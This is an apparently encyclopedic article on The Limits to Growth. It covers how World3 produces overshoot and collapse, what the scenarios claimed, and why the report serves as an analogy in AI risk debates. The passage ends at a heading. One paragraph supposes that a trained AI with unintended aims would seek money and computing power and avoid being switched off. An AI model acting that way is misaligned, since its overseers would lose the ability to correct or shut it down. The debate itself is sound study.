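# The Limits to Growth, the World3 model and their use as an analogy in debates about AI risk

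## The 1972 report and the method behind it

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, is a short book about what happens when population and industry keep growing on a finite planet. The four worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and wrote it as a report to the Club of Rome, a private association of scientists, businessmen and officials. They used a computer model, World3, to simulate the world from 1900 to 2100 under a range of assumptions. Unless they built in deliberate limits on population and industrial capital, growth ended before 2100 in a steep, uncontrolled fall in both population and industrial output. They called this collapse, by which they did not mean human extinction. The book made them famous, drew fierce attacks from economists, and has since been a standard example in arguments about whether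 anyone can foresee a global disaster.

### How the Club of Rome came to commission it

In April 1968 the Italian industrialist Aurelio Peccei and Alexander King, head of science at the OECD (the rich countries' economic forum), gathered about thirty people from ten countries in Rome to discuss the future of humanity. *History of the Club of Rome* (Mbewe, Wambua and Yusuf, 2026) reports that the meeting failed to reach a consensus but left behind a core group. Its members believed that poverty, pollution, population growth and unemployment were parts of a single problem, which they named the "problematique", and that governments fail because they deal with one part at a time. The Club therefore needed a way to follow many interactions at once, which it lacked for two years.

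The Club of Rome urgently needed a research plan when it met in Bern in June 1970. The Volkswagen Foundation had promised money if the Club could produce a workable one, but had already rejected a proposal by one member, Hasan Ozbekhan. Kleiner's *Jay Forrester's Shock to the System* describes what followed. Jay Forrester, an MIT engineer attending as a new member, sat silent through the first day until someone warned that the grant was about to lapse. He then said he thought he had the method they were looking for, and that they should come to MIT for two full weeks or not at all. He began to draw a model of the world on the flight home, and his diagrams eventually covered nine empty seats. He turned the equations into a program on the Fourth of July. By the time the visitors arrived in mid-July, his students had painted the whole model on a bedsheet that filled one wall of the classroom.

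The System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics* calls the draft from the plane World1 and the refined version World2. Forrester published World2 in June 1971 in his own book, *World Dynamics*. In *The beginning of system dynamics*, he recalls that the book had forty pages of equations in the middle and that he expected perhaps 200 readers, but three weeks later the British *Observer* reviewed it on its front page.

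The Club's executive committee meanwhile decided to pay for a larger study, and one of its members, Eduard Pestel, arranged the Volkswagen money. (Kleiner puts the promised grant at $400,000, while Mbewe and colleagues say Pestel secured $200,000.) Forrester did not want to lead the study, so the job went to his former doctoral student Dennis Meadows, who assembled seventeen people from six countries. The team built World3, and in a footnote Meadows and colleagues name Forrester's model as their prototype. World3 was more elaborate, but the System Dynamics Society describes its basic behaviour as the same. Forrester's model, which he had put together alone in a few weeks, had therefore already produced the central result of growth followed by collapse in the twenty-first century. The team added detail, data and many more runs.

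In a Club of Rome interview, *Jorgen Randers* (2025), Randers recalls that the Club's members were unimpressed when the team presented its work in Canada in 1971. Donella Meadows, a biophysicist, then wrote a new version as a book for general readers, by his account single-handedly. The team launched it at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington in March 1972. The reception was mostly hostile, which Randers says made the book famous. He and Dennis Meadows believe that publishers printed three to four million copies. Other figures run to 10 million and even 30 million, and nobody seems to have settled which is right.

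### Stocks, flows, loops and delays

In Bern, Forrester offered system dynamics, a method for modelling how things change over time. It grew out of his wartime work on automatic controls for radar aerials and gun mounts, and out of a puzzle that managers from General Electric brought him after he moved to MIT's management school in 1956. Their household-appliance plants sometimes ran three or four shifts and a few years later had to lay off half the staff. The managers blamed the business cycle. Forrester ruled columns on a notebook page for inventories, employees and orders, and worked out by hand, week by week, what the company's own rules for hiring and stocking would produce. Employment rose and fell even when incoming orders stayed constant.

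Kleiner describes one such swing, which began when retail sales rose by 10 per cent. Shops reordered, waited weeks for delivery, grew worried and ordered more than they needed. Wholesalers then did the same, and orders at the factory rose by 51 per cent. Once the goods arrived, the shops were overstocked and cut their orders, and production fell to 3 per cent below its starting level. Each decision had seemed reasonable to the person making it, but the way the parts were connected produced the swing. Forrester applied this idea first to toasters, then to cities and then to the world.

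Credit card debt illustrates the vocabulary. The debt is a *stock*, a quantity that accumulates. Purchases and interest are *flows* that add to it, and repayments are a flow that reduces it. Interest creates a *reinforcing loop*, because a larger debt incurs more interest, which makes the debt larger still. The cardholder's caution creates a *balancing loop*, because as the debt nears the most she can afford, she buys less and repays more, which brings it back down. If her statements arrive two months late, she reacts to the debt of two months ago while new purchases and interest keep adding to it. This *delay* lets the debt pass the most she can afford before she cuts back. Going past a sustainable limit because the response comes too late is *overshoot*. If the debt grows so large that the interest exceeds the most she can repay, it will keep growing even if she stops buying.

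Meadows and colleagues use the older terms "positive" and "negative" for reinforcing and balancing feedback loops. "Positive" does not imply approval, and their first example of a positive loop is the spiral of wages and prices. World3 consists of linked feedback loops. Its main stocks are population, industrial capital (factories and machines), farmland, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Births add to population in a reinforcing loop, since more people have more children, and deaths reduce it in a balancing one. Capital works the same way, since factories make the machines that equip more factories, while old machines wear out. Delays occur throughout the model, from the years a child takes to become a parent to the decades some pollutants take to harm anyone.

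*The Limits to Growth* justified using a computer model on the grounds that policymakers already rely on models, usually mental ones that nobody else can inspect. A written model opens its assumptions to criticism, and a computer can trace their consequences without error. The second advantage is narrow, because a computer traces the consequences of a mistaken assumption just as accurately as those of a sound one.

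### Exponential growth and the lily pond

A quantity grows linearly when it increases by the same amount in each period, like the savings of a miser who hides $10 under the mattress every year. It grows exponentially when it increases by the same *percentage*. If the miser instead invests $100 at 7 per cent, he has $107 after one year and $114.49 after two, and each year's gain is larger than the last. A reinforcing loop produces exactly this pattern, because the inflow is proportional to the stock. For a stock $S$ with growth rate $r$,

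$$\frac{dS}{dt} = rS, \qquad S(t) = S_0 e^{rt}.$$

$S$ takes $\ln 2 / r$ to double, whatever its starting size. In years, this is roughly 70 divided by the annual growth rate in per cent, so doubling takes about 35 years at 2 per cent and 10 years at 7 per cent.

Meadows and colleagues use a French children's riddle to show how suddenly exponential growth reaches a fixed limit. A water lily in a pond doubles in size every day and would cover the pond completely in 30 days, choking everything else in the water. The owner decides to leave it alone until it covers half the pond, which happens on day 29 and leaves one day to act. The lily covers only about 3 per cent of the surface on day 25, and about a tenth of one per cent on day 20. A pond twice the size would fill just one day later, on day 31.

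The Limits to Growth finds the same pattern in the two quantities that drive its model. World population was about half a billion in 1650 and was growing at 0.3 per cent a year, a doubling time of nearly 250 years. By 1970 it had reached 3.6 billion and was growing at 2.1 per cent a year, a doubling time of 33 years. The book explains this rise in the growth rate with the two loops. Medicine, public health and better food supply had cut the death rate, which weakened the balancing loop, while fertility had fallen only slightly. Industrial output was growing even faster than population, at 7 per cent a year between 1963 and 1968.

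The pond riddle proves nothing about the world, because the pond has a known edge and the lily cannot slow down before reaching it. The Limits to Growth acknowledged that simple extrapolation can mislead. It extended the growth rates of the 1960s to the year 2000, which gave Japan an income per head more than twice that of the United States, and immediately added that the figures would almost certainly not come true. It argued that anyone who rejects such an extrapolation must believe that some feedback loop will change in strength, and should be able to say which loop, by how much and when. The World3 model was an attempt to specify those changes.

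### What the authors concluded

*The Limits to Growth* drew three conclusions. First, if the growth trends in population, industrialisation, pollution, food production and resource depletion continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within one hundred years, and the most probable result would be a "rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity". Second, people could alter those trends and establish a stable state, called global equilibrium, that met everyone's basic material needs. Third, the sooner people began working towards that state, the better their chances of reaching it.

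The first statement is a conditional warning. It warns of harm if the world stays on its current course, but leaves open whether the world will do so. The hundred years it covers also run until about 2072, so they have not yet ended. The authors also insisted that their graphs did not predict particular values in particular years, but Brian Hayes, who rebuilt World3 line by line for *Computation and the Human Predicament* (American Scientist, 2012), found the book full of blunt statements about the future.

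### The editions of 1992 and 2004

Three of the four authors, all but Behrens, wrote two follow-up books. *Beyond the Limits* (1992), written for the twentieth anniversary, used a revised model, World3-91, and data produced since 1972, and it replied to critics. *Limits to Growth: The 30-Year Update* (2004) used a further version, World3-03, and presented ten scenarios, compared with twelve in the first book. Hayes judged that the changes to the model were subtle and that the conclusions were the same.

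The diagnosis did change between 1972 and 2004. In *A Synopsis*, of the 2004 edition, Meadows, Randers and Meadows write that the world was still comfortably within what the planet could carry in 1972. In 1992 they argued that humanity had already passed its limits in many areas and needed to get back below them. By 2004 they were far more pessimistic than at the start and thought the world had squandered thirty years. The signs of overshoot they list come from observation, not from World3: shrinking glaciers, 75 per cent of ocean fisheries fished at or beyond capacity, and 38 per cent of farmland degraded. These are serious findings about particular resources, but it is harder to establish whether they add up to overshoot of the whole economy, because an economy in overshoot can keep growing for a while, with output figures much like those of a healthy one.

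In 1972 Randers thought the main problem was scarcity of resources. By 2000 he had decided it was climate change, and he now says the world will not run out of food or minerals. The Club of Rome never officially adopted either update.

### Why the report comes up in arguments about AI

The argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control, starts from how developers make these systems, not from limits on resources. Developers train a system by rewarding results rather than writing out the behaviour they want, so it can earn the reward while acting on aims that they never intended and cannot easily detect. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money and computing power, and harder to achieve after being switched off, so a capable system with the wrong aim would tend to acquire money and computing power and avoid being switched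 off. If it also surpassed people at planning, persuasion and research, they might be unable to correct it. AI that helps to build better AI adds a reinforcing loop, which could widen this gap in ability faster than governments and laboratories respond. Critics dispute every step, especially the claims that trained systems will have stable aims of their own and that greater ability would give them control.

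This leaves both sides arguing about an event without precedent, so they look for similar warnings from the past. The report is an obvious candidate because technically trained people at a leading university used computers to warn that exponential growth would end in global disaster, and asked for restraint before the damage was plain to see. More than fifty years later, there has been no global collapse. Sceptics about AI catastrophe therefore cite the report as a false prophecy by clever people who trusted their projections too much and underrated human ingenuity. People who fear such a catastrophe cite it as a warning about the twenty-first century that the public misread as a failed forecast about the twentieth. They also borrow its reasoning about a fast reinforcing loop, an unseen limit and a slow response, because they fear the same combination in AI.

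## How World3 turns growth into overshoot and decline

World3 has about 150 equations, but only a few of them produce the collapse in the standard run, the scenario in which people carry on as they did before 1970. Population and industry multiply, the forces that could slow them act decades late, and the ores and fuels that industry needs can only be depleted. Putting numbers into those few equations helps explain why extra resources or cleaner factories only delay the decline in the model.

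### The five sectors

Brian Hayes, in American Scientist, likens a diagram of the model to the plan of an oil refinery. Vats hold the stocks, pipes carry the flows, and the levels in some vats open or close the valves on others. He counts 12 equations for levels and 21 for flows. The remaining hundred or more equations link one part of the model to another, for example by converting food per person into years of life. The equations use more than 400 constants, starting values and table entries. The computer starts with the levels for 1900, calculates the flows they produce, updates the levels, and repeats until 2100.

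The population sector begins with 1.6 billion people in four age groups. Births depend on the number of women aged 15 to 44 and on how many children each has. Deaths depend on life expectancy, which the program calculates by multiplying a base figure by factors for food, health services, pollution and crowding. Hayes points out that the team could just as well have added these factors, with very different results. With multiplication, a single factor of zero would reduce life expectancy to zero, so the program keeps it between 20 and 80 years.

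In WhyNot's *World3*, a software version of the model, industrial capital is worth $210 billion in 1900. The yearly output of this capital goes to four uses: consumer goods, farm inputs such as tractors and fertiliser, service capital such as schools and hospitals, and new factories, which get only what is left after the other three.

In World3, farmers start with 0.9 billion hectares and could clear another 2.3 billion. Extra food becomes steadily more expensive, as shown in tables from the 1974 documentation and reproduced in WorldDynamics, an open reconstruction of the model. Clearing a hectare costs less than $300 at first, but $7,400 once only a tenth of all potential farmland remains uncleared. Spending the first $40 a year on fertiliser and other inputs triples a hectare's yield, but spending $1,000 a year raises it only to ten times the original.

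World3 combines all ores and fossil fuels into a single stock of nonrenewable resources. The stock holds a trillion (10¹²) units in 1900, where one unit is roughly what the average person used in a year around 1970. Meadows and colleagues described this as a 250-year supply at the 1970 rate of use and thought it was generous. Use per person rises with income and levels off at seven times the 1970 world average, about the US level at the time.

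The pollution sector covers only long-lived substances that spread around the globe, such as lead, mercury and stable pesticides. Industry and farming release them, natural processes slowly break them down, and whatever remains damages soil and shortens lives. In World3's tables, pollution harms soil much more than it harms people. At ten times the 1970 level, it shortens life by 1 per cent but destroys a tenth of the soil's fertility every year, and the soil recovers only gradually. Until pollution reaches extreme levels, it therefore kills people in the model mainly by causing hunger.

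### The loops that drive growth and the loops that slow it

Growth comes from births and from reinvested capital. The capital loop matters most in the standard run, and its main equations are short. Let $K$ be industrial capital and $Y$ its yearly output. Then

$$Y = \frac{(1-f)K}{v}, \qquad \frac{dK}{dt} = sY - \frac{K}{L}.$$

Here $f$ is the share of capital that industry must devote to obtaining resources, $v$ is the number of dollars of capital needed to produce a dollar of output a year, $s$ is the share of output that goes into new factories, and $L$ is the average life of a factory or machine. Climatematch Academy, which teaches climate modelling, uses a life of 14 years in its code for World3. (The full model has a further factor for shortages of labour.) Dividing by $K$ gives the growth rate of capital:

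$$\frac{1}{K}\frac{dK}{dt} = \frac{s(1-f)}{v} - \frac{1}{L}.$$

Capital grows as long as reinvestment exceeds depreciation, which is fixed at 7 per cent of the capital stock a year. Reinvestment shrinks whenever mining takes more capital or farming and services take more output.

Growth also sets off balancing loops. More people means less food for each, which raises the death rate. Scarcer food draws investment into farming. Agriculture takes 10 per cent of industrial output when people have as much food as they want at their income, and 20 per cent when they have half that much. Higher incomes lead parents to want fewer children. Poorer ores cost more to mine, and pollution harms soil and health. If all these loops acted promptly, population and capital could level off gently below their limits.

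Several processes in World3 respond only after long delays. Parents take 20 years to adjust the family size they want to changes in income, a lag the team called the social adjustment delay. A young population can keep growing for up to 70 years after fertility falls below replacement, because so many of its future parents have already been born. Pollutants take 20 years, on average, to travel from factory or field to where they do harm. Wolfram's version of the model lists this figure as the persistent pollution transmission delay. The program passes pollution through three successive holding stages, so one year's release arrives spread over many years.

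The insecticide DDT shows how such a delay affects policy. Meadows and colleagues used a separate model of its path through air, soil, plankton and fish, and assumed that the world began to cut its use in 1970 and stopped in 2000. In the model, the amount in fish kept rising for more than ten years after the cuts began, and returned to its 1970 level only in 1995. If people had waited for visible harm before cutting their use of DDT, the harm would therefore have kept getting worse for a decade after they acted.

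### The standard run, step by step

From 1900 to 1970, the simulated world roughly follows the real one. Population rises from 1.6 to 3.5 billion and industrial output grows exponentially, yet 95 per cent of the original resource stock is still in the ground in 1970.

The rest of the resource stock is used up much faster. Suppose that use in 1970 is 1/250 of the remaining stock and grows by 4 per cent a year. Half of the original stock is then gone by about 2014, and another fifth is used over the next eight years. This simple calculation leaves out the rising costs that slow growth in World3, but it explains why the trouble arrives so suddenly.

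Industry takes the richest and most accessible deposits first. The remaining deposits are deeper, thinner or more remote, and need more machinery for each tonne. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, explains that the team based this relation on data such as the cost of oil exploration in the United States. In the model, extraction takes 5 per cent of industrial capital until nearly half of the resources are gone, an assumption that accounts for improvements in mining technology. Its share then climbs steeply.

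The table below shows growth rates calculated by putting the model's extraction shares into the growth equation, assuming in round figures that three dollars of capital produce one dollar of output a year and that 30 per cent of output goes into new factories.

| Resources remaining | Share of capital used for extraction | Yearly growth of industrial capital |
|---|---|---|
| 60% or more | 5% | +2.4% |
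| 50% | 10% | +1.9% |
| 40% | 20% | +0.9% |
| 30% | 50% | −2.1% |
| 20% | 70% | −4.1% |

In the standard run, industry starts to shrink when about 37 per cent of the original resources are still in the ground, because extracting them takes too much of the machinery that used to make other things, including more machinery. In the model's equations, the share of machinery needed for extraction depends only on how much of the original stock remains, not on how much industry extracts in a given year, so the share does not fall when a shrinking economy uses less.

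The capital loop now drives decline, as less capital means less output, less reinvestment and so less capital the next year. Farming and services decline with industry because they now depend on it for fertiliser, pesticides, hospital equipment and above all energy. As inputs fall, yields drop back along the same curve they rose on, gently at first and then steeply. Hunger draws more investment into farming, which leaves even less for industry.

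In the 1974 documentation, industrial output per person peaks in about 2015, but population keeps rising until about 2030. Between those dates, a growing number of people share a shrinking output, until lack of food and health care pushes the death rate above the birth rate. Falling incomes worsen the shortage, because poorer parents in the model want more children, as they did in the past. Meadows and colleagues did not rely on these dates, only on growth ending well before 2100.

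### The conditions for overshoot

Overshoot requires growth, a limit, and either a response that comes too late or a limit that growth itself erodes. A response can be late because of inattention, faulty data, a false theory of how the system works, deliberate attempts to mislead, or momentum, according to Meadows and colleagues' synopsis of the 2004 edition.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) used the example of a driver to explain the danger of delays. There is always a short delay between seeing an obstacle and braking, and a longer one before the car slows, but people cope with both by keeping their speed down. A blindfolded driver relying on a passenger's instructions would face a longer delay, so they would have to drive more slowly to be safe and would crash if they kept accelerating. A delay is harmless while little is changing but becomes dangerous as change speeds up.

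A worked example shows how much growth and delay matter. Let a quantity grow at a steady rate $r$, and let it reach its limit $M$ at time zero. Nobody responds until $T$ years later, when growth stops at once. By then the quantity is

$$x(T) = M e^{rT},$$

so it has passed the limit by a factor of $e^{rT}$. At 4 per cent growth and a delay of 20 years, this is $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2. The quantity ends up at more than twice the level that could last.

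| Growth per year | 10-year delay | 20-year delay | 40-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 2% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 4% | 1.5 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 7% | 2.0 | 4.1 | 16.4 |

The size of the overshoot depends only on the growth rate multiplied by the delay, so halving either has the same effect. At 7 per cent, the rate at which world industrial output was growing in the 1960s, a 20-year delay would carry output to four times its limit. The formula also gives the point at which people would have to act to stop exactly at the limit. With 4 per cent growth and a 20-year delay, they would have to act when the quantity reaches 45 per cent of the limit, long before it does any harm.

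The formula is cruder than World3. It assumes no response for $T$ years and then a complete one, whereas World3's feedback loops strengthen gradually and several delays overlap. The overshoot is smaller than the formula predicts if people start to slow down early, and larger if they respond only partially. The formula also assumes that someone can stop the growth.

A population can exceed what its land can feed and then fall back to a level the land can support, without collapsing. The outcome is worse if the population damages the land while it is too large. Deer without predators strip their range so thoroughly that the soil erodes, and the range then feeds fewer deer than before. If overuse lowers the limit at a rate $d$ while growth continues at a rate $r$, the quantity exceeds the limit by a factor of $e^{(r+d)T}$ after $T$ years. Erosion of 2 per cent a year raises the factor from 2.2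 to 3.3. Overshoot can happen even without a delay, if a quantity stops growing at the limit and the limit then falls.

Meadows and colleagues built such erosion into World3 in several places. Intensive farming wears out soil, so land yielding five times its natural fertility lasts only about a twentieth as long as land yielding no more than its natural fertility. Pollution slows its own breakdown, which takes twice as long when pollution is at 26 times its 1970 level. Nonrenewable resources are the extreme case, since every unit used is permanently lost.

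A much smaller model suggests that collapse differs from a temporary setback because of erosion, meaning permanent damage to nature's capacity to renew itself. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (Badoual, Grammaticos and colleagues, 2026) used only four equations, for population, renewable resources, nonrenewable resources and accumulated reserves. When people permanently damaged this capacity, the population always collapsed. When the capacity could recover, even after a delay, the population could survive in the long run, and late measures often still prevented extinction. Four equations are far easier to check than World3's 150, but they cannot settle the harder question of whether the damage in the real world is permanent.

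### What the model leaves out

World3 contains one population, one resource and one class of pollutant for the whole planet. It has no countries, trade or migration, and does not separate rich people from poor. A famine in one region and a surplus in another cancel out in its average of food per person, so local disasters may not appear in its results. The 2004 version has two classes of pollutant but is otherwise about as coarse.

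Treating all resources as one stock also involves an unstated assumption about substitution. Turner describes two extremes. If industry can replace any material with another, the relevant stock is the sum of them all, and a shortage of copper is only a minor problem. If it cannot, the scarcest essential material limits everything else. The real economy is somewhere in between, and the right size for the stock depends heavily on where.

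The model also has no wars, epidemics, corruption, natural disasters or military spending. In the synopsis of the 2004 edition, Meadows and colleagues argue that these omissions make it highly optimistic, as does its assumption that markets move investment to where it is needed almost without delay. They are right about those omissions, but others make the model more pessimistic. Families, governments and firms in World3 react to shortages only in ways the team wrote into the model in advance, so they cannot invent a new institution, ration fuel or change what they want from life.

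World3's omission of new behaviour matters most once growth has ended. Meadows and colleagues acknowledged that they had based the model's social behaviour on a period of growth, and that people would surely change it as population and income began to fall. By their own account, the model is valid at most up to the point where growth stops and collapse begins, so they had the least confidence in the steep declines that made its graphs famous.

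### Why more resources or better technology change the date more than the pattern

The most natural reply to the standard run is that the team guessed too low, and that the earth holds far more than a trillion units. Extra resources, however, buy surprisingly little time while use grows exponentially. If a stock would last $n$ years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate $r$, it lasts

$$t = \frac{\ln(1 + rn)}{r}$$

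years. At 4 per cent growth, a 250-year supply lasts 60 years. A 500-year supply lasts 76 years, and a 2,500-year supply, ten times the original, lasts 115. Doubling the stock can never add more than one doubling time of the growth in use, for the same reason that a lily pond of twice the size fills only one day later.

Accounting for rising prices weakens this result but doesn't overturn it. Meadows and colleagues built a separate model for chromium, of which the world had some 400 years' supply at the 1970 rate of use. As the modelled price rose, users economised and switched to other metals, and the chromium lasted 125 years, compared with 95 years if use had simply kept growing. Doubling the reserves extended the 125 years to 145. Turner similarly reports that when resource use grows by about 4 per cent a year, even large errors in estimating the capital that mining needs barely shift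 the date at which costs start to climb.

The double-resources run applies this to the whole world. In the 2004 edition's version, which also assumes better extraction technology, industry grows for 20 years longer than in the standard run. During those years it releases far more pollution, much of which does its damage only 20 years later, when industry is larger still. Soil fertility falls, food runs short, and the death rate rises. Fast-growing industry has again run into a limit that responds slowly, this time the planet's capacity to absorb waste.

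Meadows and colleagues then added technologies one at a time. World3 has no single variable for technology, so they changed the relevant numbers separately, mostly in a single step in 1975. Each row of this table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change in the 1972 runs | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None (standard run) | Resources too costly to extract |
| Twice the resources (double-resources run) | Pollution |
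| Resource use per unit of output cut to a quarter | Pollution |
| Pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Food shortage |
| Farm yields doubled | Pollution |
| Perfect birth control (comprehensive-technology run) | Eroded land, depleted resources and pollution together |

Pollution returns in the fifth row although factories still emit only a quarter as much per unit of output. Cheap resources and plentiful food let industry grow to four times its earlier size, which cancels the cut in emissions per unit. At a growth rate $r$, a one-time improvement by a factor $F$ offsets $\ln F / r$ years of growth, so at 4 per cent a fourfold improvement offsets about 35 years.

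The sectors also compete for the same capital, so trouble in one spreads to the others. With the round figures from the capital table, resources are plentiful and extraction is at only 5 per cent. If food per person falls to half of what people want, farming takes a further tenth of industrial output. If this comes entirely out of new factories, reinvestment drops from 30 to 20 per cent and capital shrinks by 0.8 per cent a year. Industry then declines even though resources are still plentiful. In the pollution-control run in the fourth row, food shortage ends industrial growth in this way.

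None of these changes affects the reinforcing loops except birth control, and its effect is limited because it prevents only unwanted births. Meadows and colleagues tested stopping population growth completely in 1975 while changing nothing else. Output per person then grew even faster, until resources ran short. Holding capital constant while population grew also failed to prevent overshoot. The model avoided overshoot only when both population and capital stopped growing, and it remained stable for long only when the technologies were included as well.

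The pattern is somewhat less fixed than it appears in the 1972 runs. Guliyeva, Bhardwaj and Becker (2025), in a paper on whether the updated World3 model can be used to examine computing's environmental impact, summarise the same scenarios in World3-03, the version behind the 2004 edition. In its comprehensive-technology run, industrial output declines as the technology becomes too expensive, but it does not collapse. Meadows and colleagues argued in 1972 that the structure of the loops matters far more than the exact numbers. This holds well for the size of the resource stock but less well for some other quantities. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) cites a 1976 test in which the model was so sensitive to certain parameters that the published results depended on tuning them.

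The result also depends on how the model represents technology. Output that doubles every 17 years eventually outweighs a single fourfold improvement in 1975. If resource use and pollution per unit of output fell by 4 per cent every year, as fast as output grew, the total burden would never rise. Critics have complained since 1972 that the model underrates technology and markets, and their complaint is strongest on this point. Meadows and colleagues answer that technology takes time, money, energy and capital, and that a society develops the technologies that suit its goals. Both sides accept the arithmetic of overshoot but disagree about whether improvement can keep pace with growth in every sector at once for a century. World3 cannot settle this because the team had to supply the rate of improvement as an assumption.

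## What the scenarios claimed and what they did not

Every graph in *The Limits to Growth* follows from assumptions that the authors chose, so the book's claims about the future depend on which of those assumptions they expected to hold. The text does not fully support either side in the dispute over whether it made predictions. Many critics have treated the graphs, and an earlier table of mineral reserves, as predictions for specific dates, while the authors have answered that they predicted nothing.

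### Forecast, projection, scenario and warning

Suppose a town's reservoir is falling during a dry summer. A *forecast* is a claim about what will happen, such as "the reservoir will be empty by October." A *projection* carries a trend forward without claiming that the trend will last, such as "at the present rate of use, and with no rain, the water will run out in 120 days." A *scenario* is one of several possible futures worked out for comparison, such as a dry autumn with a hosepipe ban and one without. A *conditional warning*, such as the report's first conclusion, is a claim about what will happen unless something changes. For the town, it could be "unless we use less water, the taps will run dry before winter."

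Suppose the town bans hosepipes and the taps keep running. The forecast was wrong, but the projection was still right if its arithmetic was correct. The scenario without a ban did not happen. The warning may have been correct, and may be the reason the town still has water. To refute the warning, a critic would have to show that the town would have had enough water without the ban.

In practice, people turn warnings into forecasts, for example by adding that the town will never agree to a ban.

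### The four main runs

Meadows and colleagues printed seven runs without deliberate limits on growth, which all end in collapse, and five that limit population, industrial capital or both. Later discussion has mostly concerned four of the twelve:

| Run | Assumptions | Outcome | Approximate dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard run | No great change in values or in how the economy works | Resources become too costly, industry declines, then population | Output per person peaks about 2015, population about 2030 |
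| Double-resources run | The same, with twice the resources | Pollution and hunger end growth, and deaths rise abruptly | Industry grows about 20 years longer (2004 version) |
| Comprehensive-technology run | Twice the resources, recycling, pollution control, doubled farm yields and perfect birth control | Eroded land, depleted resources and pollution end growth together | Growth ends before 2100 |
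| Stabilized-world run | Recycling, pollution control and soil care, with births held equal to deaths and investment equal to depreciation | Population and output stay roughly level | Population level from 1975, capital from 1990 |

The standard run's dates come from the 1974 documentation, because the team deliberately omitted the vertical scales from the 1972 graphs and kept the time axis vague. Readers could still estimate rough dates from the graphs. Peter Passell, Marc Roberts and Leonard Ross, who reviewed the book for the *New York Times* in April 1972, put the start of the fall in income per head at around 2020. So even a reader who treated the standard run as a forecast would have expected the world economy to be growing in 1990 and 2000.

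In the stabilized world, average income is about $1,800, the European average at the time and three times the world average. People have twice as much food as in 1970 and live nearly 70 years. Meadows and colleagues admitted that no society could halt population growth in a single year, so they also tried a more gradual version in which couples want two children on average and have perfect contraception. Population then grows much larger before it levels off, and each person has less, though still more than in 1970. When the team delayed the same policies until 2000, the world used about as many resources in the 25 years of delay as it had in 125 years under the earlier start. This comparison is the runs' main support for the book's advice to begin soon.

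### Whether the authors made predictions

Donella Meadows complained in a 1995 newspaper column that people kept ridiculing the book for things it never said. She wrote that it makes "no absolute predictions" and offers only "if, then" statements, some of them very optimistic. Much of the 1972 text supports her. The authors wrote that none of the computer outputs was a prediction and that they did not expect the real world to behave like the graphs. In a commentary at the back of the book, the Club of Rome's executive committee said the aim was to warn of possible crises so that people could prevent them.

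The Limits to Growth did claim to know the general shape of what was coming, and it compared this knowledge to predicting the path of a ball. Someone who throws a ball straight up can be certain that it will slow down, stop and fall, without knowing how high it will go or when it will land. The book sought the same kind of knowledge about population and industry. This was still a prediction, and it had a deadline. If the present system did not change in any major way, Meadows and colleagues wrote, growth would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest".

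That sentence is conditional, but the condition is very broad. *The Limits to Growth* reported that growth ended in collapse even under "any number of technological changes", so only deliberate limits on growth would prevent collapse, not just better mining, farming and pollution control. If population and industry were still growing in 2100 thanks to technology alone, the book would have been wrong, and its defenders could not reply that the world had changed course.

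Other passages omit this condition. The Limits to Growth considers three futures (unrestricted growth, limits that people impose on themselves and limits that nature imposes) and judges only the last two possible. Near the end, it states a suspicion that the growth phase cannot last another hundred years. This is a forecast that growth will end by about 2070, whether or not people choose to end it. Only the prediction of collapse remains conditional. Donella Meadows was therefore right about the particular failures that critics attributed to the book, but the phrase "no absolute predictions" goes too far.

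Publishers were less careful than the authors. *Less of Us* (Florenitus, 2026), a hostile blog post, quotes a back cover that predicts collapse "Possibly within as little as 70 years" unless drastic changes come very soon, and that calls the scientists' conclusions "inescapable". That wording does not appear on the 1972 Universe Books paperback of Meadows and colleagues. Its back cover suggests that the earth probably cannot support present growth rates much beyond 2100, "if that long". Seventy years from 1972 is 2042, about a decade after population peaks in the standard run. The 70-year blurb exaggerated the authors' certainty more than it distorted their timing, and it does not support the idea that they expected disaster by 2000.

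### The table of mineral reserves

The claim that oil or gold should have run out long ago comes from an earlier chapter, which deals with limits one at a time before the book introduces World3. In that chapter, The Limits to Growth uses US Bureau of Mines figures for a table of 19 minerals and fuels. The table lists the known reserves of each, meaning the deposits that companies had already found and could extract at a profit. It also lists how many years those reserves would last at the rate of use at the time, a number the book calls the static reserve index.

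They considered the static index misleading because the use of every mineral in the table was growing. They therefore calculated an exponential reserve index, which assumes that use goes on growing at the same rate. Let $C$ be the present yearly use, $R$ the known reserves and $r$ the yearly growth in use. Total use over the next $T$ years is

$$\int_0^T C e^{rt}\,dt = \frac{C\,(e^{rT}-1)}{r}.$$

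The reserves run out when this total equals $R$. Solving for $T$, with $s = R/C$ for the static index, gives the formula already applied to World3's resource stock:

$$T = \frac{\ln(rs+1)}{r}.$$

For oil, the book gives 31 years of supply at constant use and growth of 3.9 per cent a year:

$$T = \frac{\ln(0.039 \times 31 + 1)}{0.039} = \frac{\ln 2.209}{0.039} \approx 20 \text{ years}.$$

To allow for new discoveries, the authors repeated the calculation with five times the known reserves. This replaces 31 by 155 and gives about 50 years. Gold had 11 years of supply and growth of 4.1 per cent, so

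$$T = \frac{\ln(0.041 \times 11 + 1)}{0.041} = \frac{\ln 1.451}{0.041} \approx 9 \text{ years},$$

or 29 years with five times the reserves.

These numbers are conditional projections. Oil lasts 20 years if its use keeps growing by 3.9 per cent a year and nobody adds to the known reserves. *The Limits to Growth* adds that real availability would depend on ore grades, costs, mining technology, demand and substitutes, and illustrates this with a more detailed model of chromium.

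The table also played almost no part in the runs. World3 uses a single 250-year stock that does not distinguish oil from gold, and *The Limits to Growth* mentions the table's static indices only to show that 250 years was generous. In the standard run, industry grows well into the twenty-first century, which would make little sense if the book had predicted that the world would use up its oil, gas, copper, lead and zinc by 1994. The book concluded that most important minerals would be "extremely costly" in a hundred years, around 2070, if demand kept growing exponentially.

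### How the table became a failed prophecy

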